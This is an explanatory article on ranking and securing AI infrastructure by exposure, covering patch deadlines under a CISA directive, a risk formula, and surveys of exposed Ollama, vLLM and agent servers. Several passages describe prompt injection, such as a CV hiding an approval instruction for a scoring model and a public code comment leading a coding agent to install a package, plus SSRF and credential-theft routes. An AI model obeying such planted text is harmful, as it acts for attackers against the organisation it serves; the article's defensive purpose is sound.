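# Securing AI infrastructure by exposure: public endpoints, agents, internal compute and development environments

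## The parts of an AI system and what exposure means

AI infrastructure is the programs, machines and stored data that an organisation uses to run AI models or build its own. It includes the servers that answer requests to a model, the software that connects models to company records and other tools, the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the calculation, and the laptops on which staff write and test code. Most of it is ordinary information technology. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies jointly note that AI systems face many of the same threats as other IT because they run on software and hardware and exchange data over networks. The agencies advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing security programme.

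Few organisations can secure every part of an AI system at once, so most need to decide what to secure first, and they can base that order on exposure. A component's exposure is the set of people and sources that can get input to it by connecting to it, writing something it reads or supplying software it installs. Its onward reach is what an attacker who takes it over can get to next. Working out either one requires a map of the system's parts.

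### One request and the parts it passes through

Suppose that a retailer has built an assistant for its support staff, and an employee asks it whether a customer's refund has gone out.

The question first reaches the application, the web page or app where the employee types. The application then authenticates the employee. Authentication is the step in which a person or program proves its identity before a system accepts its request. People usually authenticate with a password or a hardware token. Programs often use an API key, a long secret string sent with each request. Anyone with a copy of the key can use it until its owner cancels it. Many programs also run under a service account, which belongs to a piece of software and has its own permissions.

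Before calling a model, the application searches a retrieval store, a database of company documents, for passages close in meaning to the question. It pastes the best passages into the prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt then contains the company's standing instructions, the employee's question and some paragraphs from a refund policy or an old customer email, all in one run of text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel, which lets an attacker put instructions where the developer expected data.

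The prompt then goes to an AI gateway, a server such as LiteLLM that holds the keys for several model providers and passes requests to them. The company can give each team a substitute key with a spending limit. The gateway forwards the prompt to an outside provider or to the company's own model server, which is software, such as Ollama or vLLM, that loads a model and answers requests. An endpoint is any network address at which a model or AI service accepts requests. A company that only rents models has no model server to maintain. A company that serves its own models should consider the same serving risks as firms that create models, according to Google's *SAIF risk map components*, part of its Secure AI Framework.

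The model described so far only produces text. To look up a refund, the retailer needs an agent, which is a model that can act by using tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt. The model then runs again on the longer prompt, and this loop repeats until the task is done.

Many companies connect the tools through MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol. The protocol is designed so that a host application opens a separate client for each server, keeps the full conversation and passes each server only the context it needs. This limits the data each server receives but does much less to control what the server sends back. Tool results go into the prompt, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that tools can return arbitrary instructions to the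 model this way. An MCP server can be a remote service or a process on the user's own computer. This affects exposure because other people may be able to connect to a remote service, while a local process is a program that somebody chose to install.

### What stands behind the request

A model server needs processors to run on and a model to load. The processors often belong to a GPU cluster, a group of machines that share work. Ray, a common framework for this, runs the code that developers submit across many machines. Programs on a cluster usually run in containers. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs and separates it from other programs on the same machine, though these programs all share one operating system kernel.

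How well the separation works depends on the configuration. Microsoft's *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (2026) explains that workflow engines, servers that run multi-step jobs automatically, are often deployed close to automation secrets. If an engine can use the container software's control socket, it can query the settings of neighbouring containers, which may include cloud keys and database passwords.

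Rented machines add an easily overlooked part, the metadata service. Most cloud providers run one, and a virtual machine can query it for information about itself. This lets programs find their settings without anyone typing them in. The responses can include credentials and start-up scripts that contain further secrets, according to *Unsecured Credentials*, a page from Amazon Web Services. An attacker who can run a program on the machine can often make the same query.

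The model comes from a model store. Google distinguishes the checkpoints saved during training from the finished models that a team publishes to a central hub. Both contain weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine its behaviour. An attacker who alters the weights changes what the model does without changing any code, so Google treats attacks on weights as potentially as damaging as attacks on code in traditional software.

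The development environment is further back and consists of the laptops, notebooks, code repositories and build systems that staff use to make and test software and models. A notebook is a document that combines text with code that users can run, often on a powerful shared machine. A repository stores source code and its history. A build system takes code from the repository, fetches the outside packages the code depends on, tests the result and produces the program that goes into production. Production means the systems that serve real users and hold real data.

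Google notes that running a model generally requires the framework code used to train it. That code usually ships separately from the model, so the same third-party package can be on a researcher's development laptop and on the production server that handles customer requests.

### Three routes to a component

The familiar network route exposes a component to everyone who can connect to it, which may mean the whole internet, the company's staff or a single other program. NIST's taxonomy has a similar but narrower category, "query access", for attackers who can send requests to a model. The network route also includes attackers who connect to a server but have no interest in the model. Ray's *Security* page explains that calls to the dashboard's interfaces can lead to code running on the cluster, just as submitting a job does, and tells users to restrict these tools to trusted parties.

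Official rules tend to define exposure by this route alone. A directive from the US cyber agency CISA requires federal agencies to tag assets that outsiders can reach at a routable IP address, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

The content route is open to anyone whose text ends up in a prompt. Attackers use it for prompt injection, which means placing text in what a model reads so that the model follows their instructions. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. A recruiting system scores CVs with a language model, and a candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate has no account on the system and never connects to it, because the recruiter's software brings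 the text in. A firewall filters network connections, so it would not normally block a CV that the company asked for. NIST calls the attacker's position "resource control", because the attacker controls a document or web page that the model will later read.

The software route exposes an organisation to the people whose code it installs. Programmers usually install packages published by strangers, which in turn install other packages, and all of this code runs with the permissions of whoever installed it. Staff who work on AI also download models and plugins. The Australian Signals Directorate describes attackers who publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones. It adds that some agents load new packages while they are running, so a person no longer always chooses what to install.

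NIST also lists control over training data and control over the model as positions an attacker can hold. Both fit the three routes fairly well. A company that trains on text from the web takes in other people's writing by the content route, but earlier than a chatbot would. A company that downloads a finished model is exposed by the software route to whatever the model's maker did to it.

The routes are independent, so closing one does not close the others. An assistant that sorts a company's incoming mail can run on a machine that accepts no outside connections and still process text from anyone who knows an address at the company. A developer's laptop may also accept no outside connections, yet it runs code by hundreds of package authors. Conversely, anyone can reach a model server on the public internet, but if it has no access to documents or tools, it has almost no content exposure,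 because it processes only the text its callers type.

### Exposure, vulnerability and onward reach

A vulnerability is a flaw in a component that an attacker can use. Publicly known software flaws get a public identifier, called a CVE, and usually a severity score from 0 to 10. Exposure describes where a particular copy of the software runs and what input it receives.

Ray again illustrates the difference. OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a case of remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. Its score is 9.8, in the critical band, because the attack works over a network, is not complex, requires neither an account nor any action by a user, and does high damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The entry also records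 that the vendor, Anyscale, considers the report irrelevant because Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network.

The two positions are compatible. The 9.8 score describes what an attacker can do after connecting, and the vendor's reply is that no attacker should be able to connect. Whether a given company is in danger depends on who can reach its cluster, which the database cannot record and the score does not reflect.

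A system can also be exposed without having a flaw to patch. Current language models don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data in a prompt, and David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully fixed because of this. An agent running fully updated software with no open CVEs can still be exposed to everyone whose text it reads.

Onward reach is what an attacker can get to after the takeover. A gateway does rather little itself, but Microsoft says it may hold or be able to retrieve the keys for outside model providers, its own master keys, records of the substitute keys, database connection strings and tenants' policy data. An attacker who controls the gateway can get into all the systems those secrets open. David C suggests estimating an agent's onward reach by assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to its tools. A test server with no secrets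 and no connections to other systems has very little onward reach, however many people can connect to it.

Attackers use onward reach for lateral movement, moving from one compromised system to others inside the same organisation. MITRE's *Lateral Movement*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, lists several methods that apply to the parts described above. An attacker can present a stolen access token instead of logging in, add malicious code to an internal repository that colleagues will open, or send commands through the software the company uses to deploy its programs.

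An attacker who controls one component can use it to reach the components it connects to. For example, a GPU cluster that accepts connections only from internal machines is closed to outsiders until one of them controls an internal machine. A component's exposure therefore depends on what an attacker already controls, so assessing it once, from the standpoint of a stranger on the internet, is only the first step.

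### Four groups of components

For practical work, the parts of an AI system fall into four groups, according to how input most easily reaches them. Public endpoints are the model servers, gateways and workflow servers that have an address on the internet. Tool-connected agents take in outside text and can act on it. Internal compute consists of clusters, schedulers and shared GPUs. Development environments are where the code and models come from.

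| Group | Network: who can connect | Content: whose text goes in | Software: whose code it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public endpoints | Anyone on the internet | The callers; other outsiders only if retrieval or tools sit behind the endpoint | Makers of the server software and of the models it loads |
| Tool-connected agents | Often staff only | Anyone who can write an email, web page or file that the agent reads | Makers of local MCP servers and plugins |
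| Internal compute | Anyone already on the internal network | Few people, apart from the authors of training data | Staff who submit jobs; makers of frameworks and models |
| Development environments | Usually nobody outside | Authors of the code and web pages that a coding agent reads | Makers of every package, model and editor extension that a developer installs |

The cells describe typical arrangements, which a single setting can change. If someone opens a notebook server to the internet so they can work from home, it becomes a public endpoint, even if the company's inventory lists it as something else.

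Some components belong to two groups. A coding agent on a developer's laptop is a tool-connected agent inside a development environment. An attack on it can start through the content route and continue through the software route, without anyone connecting to the laptop. For example, a stranger writes a comment on a public code project, the agent reads it, and the text causes the model to install a package that the stranger has published.

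## How to rank AI components by exposure

Once an organisation knows who can get input to each of its components, it can start to rank them. The US government has a rule for a narrower version of this problem, deciding which known software flaws to fix first. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive dated 10 June, requires federal civilian executive branch agencies to set patching deadlines by risk, and exposure is one of the four factors they must consider. The directive exempts national security systems and certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies.

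Agencies had 60 days to revise their procedures and must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies cloud services, has adopted the same date for its providers, with a grace period until March. The directive doesn't bind other companies, but it is a good starting point because the whole rule fits in one table.

### Four questions and sixteen combinations

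An agency answers four yes-or-no questions about each flaw on each machine. CERT/CC, a vulnerability research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines the terms in its guide *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*.

- Is the machine publicly exposed? It is if untrusted people, or people who haven't logged in, can access it over a public network such as the internet. Its physical location makes no difference.
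- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog, CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited?
- Is the flaw automatable? It is if attackers can reliably automate the first four stages of an attack, from finding targets to exploiting the flaw.
- Does the flaw give an attacker total control or only partial control? Control is total if the attacker can dictate everything the software does or read all the information on the system.

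The last three answers describe the flaw and are the same for everyone, so CISA commits to publishing them. Agencies have to work out the first answer themselves. The four answers can combine in sixteen ways.

| In KEV catalog | Automatable | Control | Deadline if publicly exposed | Deadline if not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, with forensic triage | 3 days, with forensic triage |
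| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, with forensic triage | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next upgrade |

These are calendar days, and "next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. According to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*, senior CISA official Chris Butera told reporters that a flaw with three or more of the four attributes gets three days. This shortcut is consistent with all sixteen combinations. A flaw in the KEV catalog never gets more than 14 days.

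Summaries of the directive disagree about the deadline for a known-exploited flaw that gives attackers total control of a machine outsiders can't reach. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) puts every such flaw in the three-day group, whether or not attackers can automate the attack. The directive's own table allows 14 days if they can't. Netzer's *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) and DePinto and Wang's *How CISA’s BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization* both reproduce that table, and CERT/CC's version agrees with it. So an agency that finds such a flaw in an internal GPU scheduler has 14 days to fix it if attackers must do part of the work by hand, and three days if they can automate it.

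Forensic triage is a check for signs that an attacker has already got in, which is needed because a patch doesn't remove an intruder. CISA's guidance, as summarised by Inside Privacy, sets a schedule that starts when CISA adds the flaw to the catalog. Staff have two hours to decide whether the case needs triage. Within the first day they save whatever a shutdown would erase, such as the contents of memory, and only then apply the patch. They analyse the evidence on the second day and report by the end of the third. Teams can easily get this order wrong with AI services that run in containers, because they usually patch a container by replacing it, which can destroy the traces an attacker left in the old one.

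### Why most flaws can wait

Most organisations can't patch everything quickly. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of the breaches in the company's yearly study began with attackers exploiting a vulnerability. For the first time in the study's 19 years, this was a more common way in than stolen credentials. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in the KEV catalog in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix them rose from 32 to 43 days, according to Information Security Buzz's (2026) coverage of the same study.

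The slowdown seems to come from a growing workload rather than a lack of effort. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion patching records that Qualys, a security company, gave Verizon. Saeed Abbasi, a Qualys researcher, counts instances, meaning one flaw on one machine. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of instances were still open, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days. (This is much shorter than Verizon's 43 days, probably because fixing one machine takes less time than fixing every copy of a flaw.) Meanwhile, the number of instances rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair can keep up, but Qualys promotes such a system, so this conclusion deserves more caution than the counts.

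CISA's new rule lets agencies postpone most of the work. In a trial on only one large agency's records, 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and about 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. A company that runs many public model servers would probably have a larger three-day group, because more of its vulnerabilities would be on exposed systems.

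Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, said on LinkedIn that he expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. Butera says CISA chose three days over 24 hours because agencies can manage three. CISA has since given agencies a short deadline to deal with exploited flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) was published on the Tuesday of that week in late October 2026.

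### Severity scores, EPSS and SSVC

Many teams still rank flaws by severity score alone, usually the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Federal agencies had to use CVSS as their main guide until a new directive, BOD 26-04, revoked that requirement. CVSS now plays no part in the directive's deadlines. Carpenter (2026), in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*, considers this the directive's most important change.

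CVSS measures how much harm a flaw could do, but attackers use very few flaws. By mid-November, the public record for 2026 contained 100,000 new CVEs, of which 1,363, or about 1.4%, had known exploitation, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Some exploitation goes unnoticed, so the true share is higher, but a team that starts with the highest scores and works down will still spend most of its time on flaws that nobody is using. The score also doesn't reflect where each copy of the software runs.

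Ranking flaws only by CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog is a partial solution. CISA's earlier rule gave agencies 14 days to fix newer flaws in the catalog and six months to fix older ones, regardless of where the affected machine was. But a flaw enters the catalog only after attackers have exploited it.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days, and the estimate changes as new evidence arrives. In Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”*, Thorsten Rosendahl of the security group Cisco Talos argues that organisations should use EPSS alongside the directive's questions. Abbasi's figures support the idea of acting before a flaw reaches the catalog. The organisations that do this patched 63.7 million instances early in 2025, though this was only 12.1% of the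 total, and a good forecast would help others choose which patches to bring forward. But EPSS is a forecast about attackers in general, so it doesn't show whether anyone can connect to a particular company's server or what an attacker would gain by doing so.

The directive itself is an adaptation of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, or SSVC, which replaces scores with a decision tree. In the version that Netzer describes, a team answers four questions:

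- Is there no known exploitation, a public demonstration or active exploitation?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- Does it give partial or total control?
- How important is the affected system to the organisation's work (low, medium or high)?

The answers lead to an instruction to "track", "attend" or "act". CISA reduced the exploitation question to whether the flaw is in the catalog, added public exposure and left out the importance of the system. If a canteen's menu page and a gateway with the keys to every model provider have the same flaw and are both on the internet, an agency must therefore patch them by the same date. Netzer advises agencies to keep importance as an extra input of their own.

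SSVC also depends on someone having answered its questions. In its directive, CISA promises published answers for every CVE, but VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, found SSVC data for only 45.8% of them. For the rest, an agency has to judge whether attackers can automate the exploit and how much control it gives them. FedRAMP sensibly requires cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless the providers have evidence that they cannot.

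### What a CVE-based deadline misses in AI systems

All of these methods start with a CVE, and some of the worst weaknesses in AI systems never get one. For example, if an owner puts a model server on the internet without a login, any stranger can use it, but the software is working as its makers intended, so there is no flaw to list. A federal agency would have to tag the server as exposed, but the table of deadlines contains no date for ending the exposure.

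Other weaknesses, such as Ray's disputed flaw, have a CVE but no agreed fix, so a team that waits for a patch may wait indefinitely. The team can still restrict who can connect.

The scheme fits agents worst. The mail-sorting assistant, for example, runs on a machine that accepts no outside connections. Email arguably gives untrusted people access to it under CERT/CC's definition, but agencies tag machines by IP address and would probably record this one as unexposed. If the assistant's software had an automatable flaw that gave total control and was not yet in the KEV catalog, recording the machine as unexposed would extend the deadline from three days to 60. The general weakness behind prompt injection also has no CVE.

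FedRAMP requires cloud providers to evaluate whether a vulnerability is likely to be reachable over the internet. It describes this test as going beyond the directive's question about the asset. The test can cover a machine that accepts no connections but processes messages from outside.

CISA also deliberately left out of the directive what happens after a break-in. It concentrated on systems at the edge of the network because attackers who are already inside seldom need a software flaw. Help Net Security reports that they tend to use valid credentials and weak configurations, which CISA would rather address through stronger logins, hardened settings and network segmentation. That is reasonable for a rule about patches, but a company deciding what its staff should work on next needs one list that includes patches, logins and stolen keys. To make that list, it has to estimate onward reach.

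### Adding onward reach

A fuller rule treats risk as an expected loss:

risk = chance of compromise × (own loss + chance of moving on × loss there)

The chance of compromise covers a fixed period, here a year, and all three routes by which input reaches a component. Own loss is the damage an attacker can do on the component itself. The chance of moving on is the probability that an attacker who has taken over the component reaches more valuable systems from it, and the last term is the damage they could do on those systems. The directive's questions about exposure, known exploitation and automation all help to estimate the chance of compromise, as does EPSS. Its question about control relates to own loss. None of its questions relates to the chance of moving on or the damage an attacker could then do.

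The numbers in the following example are invented. Losses are in arbitrary units, where 1 is the loss of a demonstration chatbot that has no access to anything else.

| Component | Chance of compromise | Own loss | Chance of moving on | Loss there | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo chatbot | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Gateway | 0.3 | 2 | 0.5 | 40 | 6.6 |
| Developer laptop | 0.15 | 1 | 0.2 | 100 | 3.15 |
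| Closed training cluster | 0.02 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The gateway's own loss is only 2, but half of the attackers who take it over get into systems worth 40, which adds an expected loss of 20. With a 0.3 chance of compromise, the gateway's risk is 0.3 × (2 + 20), or 6.6. The laptop's risk is 0.15 × (1 + 20), or 3.15. The cluster is worth 100 by itself, but outsiders rarely reach it, so its risk is 2.

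The chatbot would rank first by exposure alone, but it ranks last by risk, at an eleventh of the gateway's figure. Its risk is this low only because attackers can't use it to reach other systems. If somebody had left a cloud key on the chatbot's server that gave attackers a one-in-four chance of reaching the same systems as the gateway, its risk would be 0.6 × (1 + 0.25 × 40) = 6.6, the same as the gateway's.

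No company can estimate these probabilities precisely, so only large differences in the ranking mean much. The gateway would still rank above the harmless chatbot even if its chance of compromise were a fifth of the estimate. The order of the laptop and the cluster is much less certain. The cluster would rank above the laptop if its chance of compromise were 3.2% instead of 2%, a difference too small for anyone to estimate reliably. A team that doesn't trust precise figures can rate each term low, medium or high and will usually find the same component at the top.

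The formula can also count a loss twice. If the valuable system that attackers reach from the laptop is the training cluster, the laptop's figure already includes attacks on the cluster by that route, and the cluster's 2% should cover only the other routes. The chance that an attacker reaches the cluster through the laptop is 0.15 × 0.2, or 3%, which is greater than the 2% for the other routes. The best way to protect the cluster may therefore be to restrict what the laptop can do there. Halving the chance that an attacker moves from the laptop to the cluster would reduce the laptop's risk from 3.15 to 1.65 without changing the laptop's exposure.

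Priority also depends on effort, because some fixes take little time. If nobody uses the demo chatbot any more, someone can switch it off in ten minutes and remove its risk of 0.6 before starting on the gateway.

### A procedure for working through the list

The ranking requires facts that few organisations have in one place. The following steps collect them in an order that also reduces risk early.

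1. Make an inventory of model servers, gateways, agents and their tools, clusters, notebooks and build systems. For each, record the software version, the credentials it holds and the person responsible. DePinto and Wang observe that repairs often stall even after a team has identified the urgent flaws, because security staff and engineers work in different tools and have different priorities. A named owner gives the security team somebody to call.

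2. Scan from outside. Starting from a machine that isn't on the company's network, check every public address and domain name the company owns, including those in cloud accounts that individual teams have opened. Anything that answers and isn't in the inventory goes into it. CISA (2026) has agencies keep its scanners' access open and confirm their exposed addresses every quarter. That is too seldom for a team that starts new model servers every week.

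3. Tag each component with who can connect to it, whose text it processes, whose software it runs and what it can reach. The scan answers only the first of these, and the owner has to supply the rest. Then estimate the terms of the formula and sort the list.

4. Take off the internet whatever doesn't need to be there. Test servers, dashboards and notebooks seldom do. Staff who work elsewhere can connect through the company's private network after logging in. This step requires no CVE and no patch, so it also deals with open model servers and disputed flaws.

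5. Patch in order of risk, and treat the directive's deadlines as upper limits, as FedRAMP tells its providers to do. Three days can be too long for a popular gateway, since attackers were exploiting a flaw in LiteLLM within 36 hours. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, save the evidence before patching.

6. Rank again when the facts change. Under the directive, a deadline moves as soon as a machine goes on or off the internet or CISA adds its flaw to the catalog. For AI systems the list of triggers should be longer and include a new tool for an agent, a new key on a gateway and a new source of documents for a retrieval store.

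Steps 4 and 6 work together. If the company moves the gateway in the example behind its private network, the chance of compromise might fall from 0.3 to 0.05. The gateway's risk would then drop to 1.1, and the developer laptop would be at the top of the list.

Some changes in exposure are harder to notice. runZero, the company where Beardsley now works, gives the example of a machine behind a firewall when a serious new flaw in that firewall becomes public. Nobody has altered the machine or its connections, and there may be no sign that anyone is exploiting the flaw, yet the machine is less protected than before. The directive's text leaves room for argument about whether the machine's deadline changes, but a company's own ranking should reflect the higher chance of compromise for everything behind that firewall.

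### Fast patching and outages

The main objection to short deadlines is that hurried patches break things. The objection became stronger in November 2026, when outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency within a week. Yuval Itzchakov, chief technology officer of the security company A Security, told Reuters that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to a Qualys count published by The Straits Times.

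The evidence that haste caused these particular outages is weaker. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) gives the known explanations, and only one clearly fits. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after the October alert about PHP had left some systems unable to restart, and that this had happened at the National Security Agency. The agency itself cited scheduled routine maintenance. The affected network carries classified information, so the directive's deadlines would not have applied to it. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, which does not suggest a rushed patch. The aviation regulator had a network malfunction, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug.

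Still, an untested patch can take down a service, and people facing a three-day deadline will test less. The directive reduces this risk somewhat by postponing most patches, which leaves more time to test the urgent ones. A company can reduce it further by removing exposure before it patches.

The invented gateway shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in its software and have a 5% chance of taking it over each day it stays on the internet. With 22 units at stake, the expected loss is 1.1 units per day. Suppose also that testing a patch takes three days, an outage means a loss of 10 units, and the chance of causing one is 10% with an untested patch and 1% with a tested one.

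- Leaving the gateway exposed during the tests costs about 3.3 for the three days and 0.1 for the remaining chance of an outage, or 3.4 in all.
- Patching at once without tests costs 1.
- Taking the gateway off the internet first might cut the daily chance of compromise to 0.2%. Three days of testing then cost about 0.13, and the total is 0.23.

On these numbers, even an untested patch is much better than leaving the gateway exposed for three days. Removing exposure first is better still, provided the loss from the disruption is less than about 0.8. It probably is for a gateway that only staff use, since they can connect through the private network. Taking a customer-facing chatbot offline would cause the outage the company wanted to avoid, so it is better to patch one copy of the service, send it a small share of the traffic and keep the old version ready, or to switch off only the feature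 that contains the flaw.

Under the directive's table, taking a machine off the internet extends the deadline for some flaws but not others. For an automatable flaw that gives total control and isn't in the KEV catalog, the deadline goes from three days to 60. If attackers are already exploiting the same flaw, it stays at three days with forensic triage. This is sensible because an automated attack can spread to the machine from any other inside the network.

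The treatment of known-exploited flaws that give total control but are hard to automate is harder to defend. Taking the machine offline moves these flaws from three days with triage to 14 days without it, even though attackers could reach the machine until then. An intruder who got in earlier may already have copied the gateway's keys and can use them from anywhere. A team that takes such a machine offline should still look for signs of a break-in, and should replace the keys if it finds any or can't rule one out.

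## Model servers open to the internet

Changing one setting can put a model server on the internet, and Ollama, one of the most popular programs for running models, has no login of its own. Ollama is free software that runs open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on the user's own hardware. By default, according to Ollama's *FAQ*, it accepts connections only from programs on the same computer, at the address 127.0.0.1. With that default, the missing login does little harm.

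### How a server ends up public

A model server usually becomes exposed because someone wants to use the model from a second computer. For example, a developer might rent a GPU machine and want to send it requests from a laptop. Ollama's FAQ explains how to change the address the server listens on, and setting it to 0.0.0.0 makes Ollama accept connections on every network the machine belongs to. That may let in only colleagues if the machine is an office desktop, but it can let in anyone on the internet if the machine is rented and has a public address.

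*Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory from the security company Cyera, states that Ollama accepts connections on all networks by default. Ollama's FAQ and SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study of exposed Ollama servers, both contradict this. Cyera may have been describing containers, where a server has to accept connections from outside the container before anyone can use it.

Cloud providers usually offer a firewall that blocks incoming connections until the customer adds a rule to allow them. A developer who can't connect may add a rule that admits every address and forget to remove it once the connection works. Firewalls on the machine itself can fail less visibly. Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* warns that Docker diverts traffic to a container's published port before it reaches the rules of ufw, a firewall tool that comes with Ubuntu. The owner can find no ufw rule that lets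 outsiders in and still have a public server, which a connection test from outside would reveal.

Ollama's developers tell users who need a login to add a proxy, a server that receives requests and passes them on. But the sample proxy configuration in Ollama's FAQ forwards every request without checking who sent it, so copying it does not add a login.

Users have asked for a built-in login in Ollama since October 2023, and LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) lists several code contributions that Ollama's developers rejected or left to stall. The developers argue that organisations use many different login systems, so Ollama should serve the model and leave logins to other software. LeakIX, which scans the internet for exposed systems, replies that nobody follows this advice. This is an overstatement, because a count of open servers leaves out those behind a working login. LeakIX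 makes a stronger argument by comparing Ollama to Redis, a database that also came without a login. Attackers took over thousands of copies of Redis, which since 2016 has refused outside connections unless the owner explicitly allows them. A similar default in Ollama would stop developers when they are about to expose a server by mistake.

vLLM, another common model server, can require a key, but its *Security* page says that it checks the key on only some of the paths at which it accepts requests. Other paths run the same models without a key, and a few let the caller pause the server or change the model's weights. An owner who tests the main path without a key and gets an error could wrongly conclude that the server is closed.

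### What a stranger can do

The simplest abuse is using the model for free. In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr describes sending "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers for the security company Intruder. About 31% answered, and some replies suggested that the server handled health questions or managed cloud systems. Across all the servers, 518 models passed requests on to commercial models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A stranger who uses one of the 518 may be running up the owner's bill.

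Strangers can also copy models. This matters little for a model that anyone can download, but LeakIX found servers with privately fine-tuned models, which their owners had trained further for their own purposes. Strangers can also delete models or create new ones with standing instructions of their choice. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a 2026 post on the newsletter Insecure Stack, describes deleting a model from a personal test server without credentials. An attacker who replaced a company's model under its old name could change the answers that employees get, and the employees might not notice.

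The danger from tools is harder to judge. SentinelLABS found that 48% of the Ollama servers in its study advertised tool calling, which it rates as the most severe risk. This doesn't show that half of these servers are connected to company tools. The program that calls a model runs any tools the model requests, and a stranger who connects directly to Ollama uses their own program.

Exposed applications built around a model are a clearer case. Marr describes an open server running Flowise, a program for building agents, where any visitor could see the list of stored credentials, though not their values, and might have used them through the connected tools. In 2025 an attacker ran malicious programs through Open WebUI, a popular chat interface for self-hosted models. SiliconANGLE's *Sysdig detects AI-assisted malware exploiting Open WebUI misconfigurations* (2025) reports that a company had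 mistakenly put a training system online with administrator rights and no login.

A stranger may also be able to use the server to contact other machines. Ollama downloads models on request, and if the caller gives a web address instead of a model name, Ollama will contact that address, even if it is inside the company's network. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* describes attackers testing this in spring 2026 on honeypots, decoy servers that researchers set up to record attacks. vLLM's documentation warns of a similar problem with image links, which could point to the cloud metadata service and its credentials.

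Old flaws stay exploitable for a long time. LeakIX found 12,269 open Ollama servers, and roughly 1,000 of them still ran versions with a 2024 flaw that lets a stranger take full control of the software's container, and often of the machine.

### What the internet-wide counts measure

The broadest count comes from Censys, which scans the whole internet. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Censys found 267,915 IP addresses running at least one of 44 AI products in July 2026, up 63% from 164,088 in October 2025. By comparison, the number of exposed industrial control systems rose by about 4% over two and a half years. In an earlier preview, Censys (2026) gave 294,000 addresses for 43 products, up from about 183,000. The total evidently depends on how Censys identifies the products, but both versions show growth of just over 60%.

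The largest group was 113,926 servers running n8n, a program that automates workflows and often holds credentials for other services. Of those that reported a version, 76.1% ran one affected by at least one critical flaw. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that this is roughly 77,000 servers and that the findings don't establish whether attackers could exploit them. A version number shows that the flawed code is present, but the attack may still require an account or a feature that the owner has switched off.

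Counts can also change very fast. The first release of OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, to include a control panel came out on 5 January 2026. Six days later, Censys found two panels on the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* gives 21,639 exposed installations for 31 January, and by 7 April there were 85,478 panels. Sabin reports just over 54,000. If that figure dates from July, like the main count, the number of panels fell by more than a third in three months.

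MCP servers are a smaller group. Censys found 12,520 of them at 8,758 addresses, according to Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026). But the protocol's specification doesn't require a login, as Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* notes.

Most of these figures count servers that anyone can connect to, including many that then require a password. Marr's scan separates the servers that require a password from those that don't.

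| Product | Servers on the internet | Open without a login | Share open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | over 5,200 | 1,652 | about 31% |
| Langflow | over 300 | 25 | about 8% |
| Flowise | over 2,650 | 92 | about 3% |
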